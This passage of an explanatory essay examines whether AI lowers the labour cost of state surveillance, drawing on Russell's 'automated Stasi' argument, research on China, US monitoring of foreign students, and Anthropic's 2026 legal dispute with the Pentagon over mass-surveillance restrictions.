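Russell treated the people who carry out surveillance only as a cost. Other writers on digital authoritarianism (a government's use of digital technology to monitor, censor and control its population) have argued that these people also limit a ruler's power. Officers in Russia's FSB who still write their own media summaries, for example, cost the state money, but any of them could also refuse an order, talk to a journalist or leave the country.

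### Who else made the comparison

Direct citations of "The automated Stasi" are hard to find in this debate, and the comparison is older than Russell's book. Nicholas Wright made it in Foreign Affairs in July 2018, though his argument was about fear rather than the labour of surveillance, which is Russell's concern. Wright wrote that self-censorship had perhaps been the Stasi's most important tool, and he expected AI to strengthen it because people would know that computers were predicting what they might do.

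The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the argument closest to Russell's. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an Atlantic essay of October 2018, he argued that twentieth-century dictatorships handled information badly because they gathered it all in one place, and that AI could turn this into an advantage. He applied the idea to secret police in March 2020, five months after Russell's book came out, writing in the Financial Times that the KGB could not follow 240 million Soviet citizens all day and could not have processed the results if it had. His book *Nexus* (2024) makes the same argument about Romania's Securitate, which had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informants in a country of more than 20 million people.

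The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright opened *The Digital Dictators*, published in Foreign Affairs in early 2020, with the Stasi. They wrote that it had between 500,000 and 2 million informants "according to some accounts", and the upper figure seems to come from the former colonel's guess. They also reported that, of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors used significantly more digital repression. This correlation doesn't show that digital repression kept them in power, since a secure and wealthy ruler can also afford more technology.

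By 2026 the claim that AI reduces the labour needed for surveillance was nearly commonplace. Citing earlier research, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI brings "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of surveillance. The journalist James Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the agency collected far more than it could analyse. He thinks AI has removed that obstacle, and that only policy and budgets now limit surveillance.

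### The people who could refuse

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, that most people will only go so far, and that using AI instead would remove this limit. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes a similar argument from a May 2025 Lawfare article, which warned that automated police and soldiers would have no conscience to restrain them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, lists the absence of a human in the loop among the features through which AI surveillance strengthens authoritarian power.

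East Germany's history supports this only in part. On the night of 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer on duty at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, opened the border to a crowd without an order. But Jäger controlled a gate, and the people who listened to calls seem hardly ever to have rebelled. In the film *The Lives of Others* (2006), a Stasi officer protects the writer he is listening to. Anna Funder, who wrote the book *Stasiland*, objected that no Stasi man had ever done this. The Stasi divided up the work and watched its own staff too closely for that to happen.

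Informants could refuse more easily, because they could stop reporting. The Stasi's loss of informants after 1986 is better evidence for Amodei's argument than any story of a heroic eavesdropper, since software that directly reads people's messages replaces much of the information those informants supplied.

Automation also reduces the number of people who might leak. If each insider has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of at least one leak among N insiders is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N. This is about 60% for the Stasi's 91,015 staff, but only 1% for a staff of 1,000. However, some insiders can leak more than others. A Stasi employee who opened mail saw some letters, while the administrator of an automated system may be able to copy most of what it holds. The Snowden leaks came from a single contractor. Automation would probably make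 leaks rarer but larger.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that replacing people with AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because a state can't jail or frighten a language model, and because automation will leave it with more redundant and disaffected citizens. The point about punishment seems weak, because a government can retrain or replace software that goes wrong, though it has to notice the problem first. Mass unemployment could threaten a regime, but automating the secret police would add little to it, since even the Stasi employed only about one East German worker in a hundred.

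The argument holds best for informants and less well for professional listeners. It holds for the people who make arrests and guard borders only if machines can do those jobs too.

### Evidence from China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues tested whether AI helps an authoritarian government keep control. The economists collected almost 3 million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, and 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that software compiles from news reports. Comparing local areas quarter by quarter, they found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

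To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police cannot influence. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Suppliers that won their first such contract also produced about 49% more software over the next two years. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) had set out a theory of this cycle, in which surveillance produces data that improve AI, and better AI improves surveillance.

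This is good evidence that AI can help a government suppress protest. It is weaker evidence for Russell's argument, because facial recognition can identify people in the street but can't follow what they say at home. Less unrest also doesn't show that the police needed fewer people. The protest data come from the news, so a local government that got better at keeping protests out of the news would look like one that had prevented them.

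Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives technology a much smaller role. Pei, a political scientist, reconstructed how China's surveillance system works from official documents and local yearbooks. He found that the system relies on civilian informants and on the Communist Party's organization, which reaches into workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods. Cameras and software came later and improved a system that already worked. Extrapolating from the local governments that published figures, Pei estimates that roughly 1% of the population, or about 14 million people, are informants, a share close to East Germany's 1 in 89.

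Pei also explains why China has no single equivalent of the Stasi. A powerful secret police can turn on the ruler, so the party divides the work among several agencies and leaves much of it to civilians. This suggests a benefit of AI to autocrats that Russell doesn't mention. They fear coups as well as revolutions, and surveillance software would not stage a coup, although the officials who run it might.

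According to a 2019 Carnegie Endowment essay, a critical question was how many countries would adopt China's model of digital surveillance. If Pei is right, few can, because the model relies on the Chinese party's roughly 100 million members as well as on cameras, and no government can import those members.

One reply to Pei is that China built the system he describes before language models could follow a conversation. Software has since begun to do work that once required informants. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that post for months, earn people's trust and get into the Signal and Telegram groups where protesters organize. He says existing models could do this. Such personas would automate the work of informants as well as analysts, at least in groups that admit people their members have met only online.

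Informants in a dormitory or village also notice things that nobody types, and party officials visit troublesome families partly to be seen. Language models look much less likely to take over these jobs than the job of reading what people write. Pei's findings therefore describe well how China built its surveillance system, but they are a weaker guide to what a new dictatorship would need. They are still evidence against the idea that software alone would be enough.

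### Rule by rewards and punishments

Russell himself has doubts about what a government could do with complete surveillance. After blackmail and tailored messages, he considers a state that rewards and punishes people directly according to their measured behaviour. Such a state treats its citizens as reinforcement learning algorithms, programs that learn by trial and error to get the highest score. He sees why this would tempt officials who think like engineers. They would reason that everyone would be better off if everyone behaved well and had a patriotic attitude, and that technology can now measure both.

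One of Russell's three objections is that living under constant monitoring and coercion harms people psychologically. A society may look harmonious while its people are miserable. Kindness also loses its meaning when it earns points, so visiting a sick friend in hospital would have no more moral significance than stopping at a red light.

He also expects the measure to stop working. According to Goodhart's law, people judged by a measure learn to improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Russell's example is universities, which have learned to raise the numbers used in rankings without improving their quality. He expects citizens would similarly learn to appear more patriotic without becoming so. His last objection is that a single standard of virtue ignores that a successful society may depend on many kinds of people contributing in different ways.

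Some of these effects may not trouble a dictator. Misery matters only to a ruler who cares about it or fears its consequences, and many rulers would welcome a loss of variety. Goodhart's law is the more practical problem, because when people earn points for praising a ruler, the ruler can no longer tell who means it. The economist Timur Kuran argued that Eastern Europeans had hidden their real opinions so well that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the governments that fell.

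This objection partly conflicts with Russell's own warning. People can easily game a score based on attendance at rallies, but it is much harder to deceive a personal operative who listens day and night and hears the jokes they tell at dinner. They would have to pretend all the time, which may be enough for a ruler who only wants obedience.

### A political problem or an AI problem?

Some readers object that surveillance doesn't belong in a book about AI. They argue that people spied on each other long before computers, that governments choose whether to do it, and that voters or legislators can stop them. They therefore hold people responsible for surveillance, not the technology.

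The objection is right about who is responsible, and Russell would presumably agree, since he put the passage in a chapter on misuse. But it depends on the false assumption that political choices stay the same when the cost of surveillance changes. A law that lets the police follow anyone in public without a warrant does little harm while it takes five cars to follow one suspect. When tracking a phone costs a few cents an hour, the police can follow everybody under the same law, although no legislator voted for that.

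Existing institutions may not be strong enough to correct this. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the surveillance researcher Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with robust oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs". Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, from licence-plate cameras in the United States to China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations. These features included gaps in regulation and users who ignored the rules meant to keep a person in control. Human refusal can't protect people if officials approve whatever the software suggests. The study covered only six systems, chosen partly because public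 documents about them exist, so it can't show how common these features are.

### Watching foreign students

The American "Catch and Revoke" policy applies AI to a group with fewer legal protections than citizens. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would check tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups. In June the department told new student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public. Three labour unions sued in October, arguing that the monitoring punished lawful opinions and frightened their members into silence.

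A government could do some of this without AI. The United States has about 1.1 million foreign students. If an official spent 15 minutes on each, reading everyone's posts once would take 275,000 hours, or about 150 officials working for a year. Reading them every week would take nearly 8,000 officials. AI would let the government monitor students continuously instead of checking their backgrounds once.

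The security argument for such checks is that a state may reasonably refuse entry to people who support terrorism, and that their public posts are relevant evidence. But it is hard to distinguish support for a terrorist group from criticism of a war. Someone has to decide what counts as support, and software then applies that decision, including any mistake in it, to everyone at once.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

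Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is about whether a supplier can refuse uses of AI that an official might accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

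In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei wrote that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can automatically assemble them into a full picture of each person's life, across the whole population.

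This is the process behind Russell's remark about amateurs, with the state as the buyer. A government that buys a data broker's files has both the broker's information about people and the power to punish them.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The two sides partly meant different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell's assurance covers a great deal if the term means tapping everyone's telephone. But the term can also include analysing data that the government has lawfully bought, which a contract for all lawful uses would allow.

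On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at a contractor who enforces restrictions openly and honestly.

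On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing as of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so they won't settle whether it may use AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk.

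A company's refusal looks like a weak substitute for the conscience of thousands of officers, and a dictator who owned his own models would not need a company's consent. Anthropic's restriction was purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

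### The security case and legal limits

Hegseth also objected to any vendor having a veto over the department, and he had a point. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a company that can forbid surveillance might later forbid something the country needs. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, and he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Analysts who can search foreign communications quickly may find spies and terrorists sooner.

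Mass collection at home has a weaker record. Ball recalls that after Snowden's leaks, the NSA could show Congress only one success from its programme, the detection of an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. This was partly because the agency could not analyse all its data in time. AI therefore strengthens both the security case for mass collection and Russell's warning, because a system that finds more terrorists in the data can also find more dissidents.

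Legislators could separate these uses better than a contract can. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned social scoring of the kind Russell criticizes and restricted live facial recognition by police in public places. But the act would not bind a modern Stasi, because it exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.
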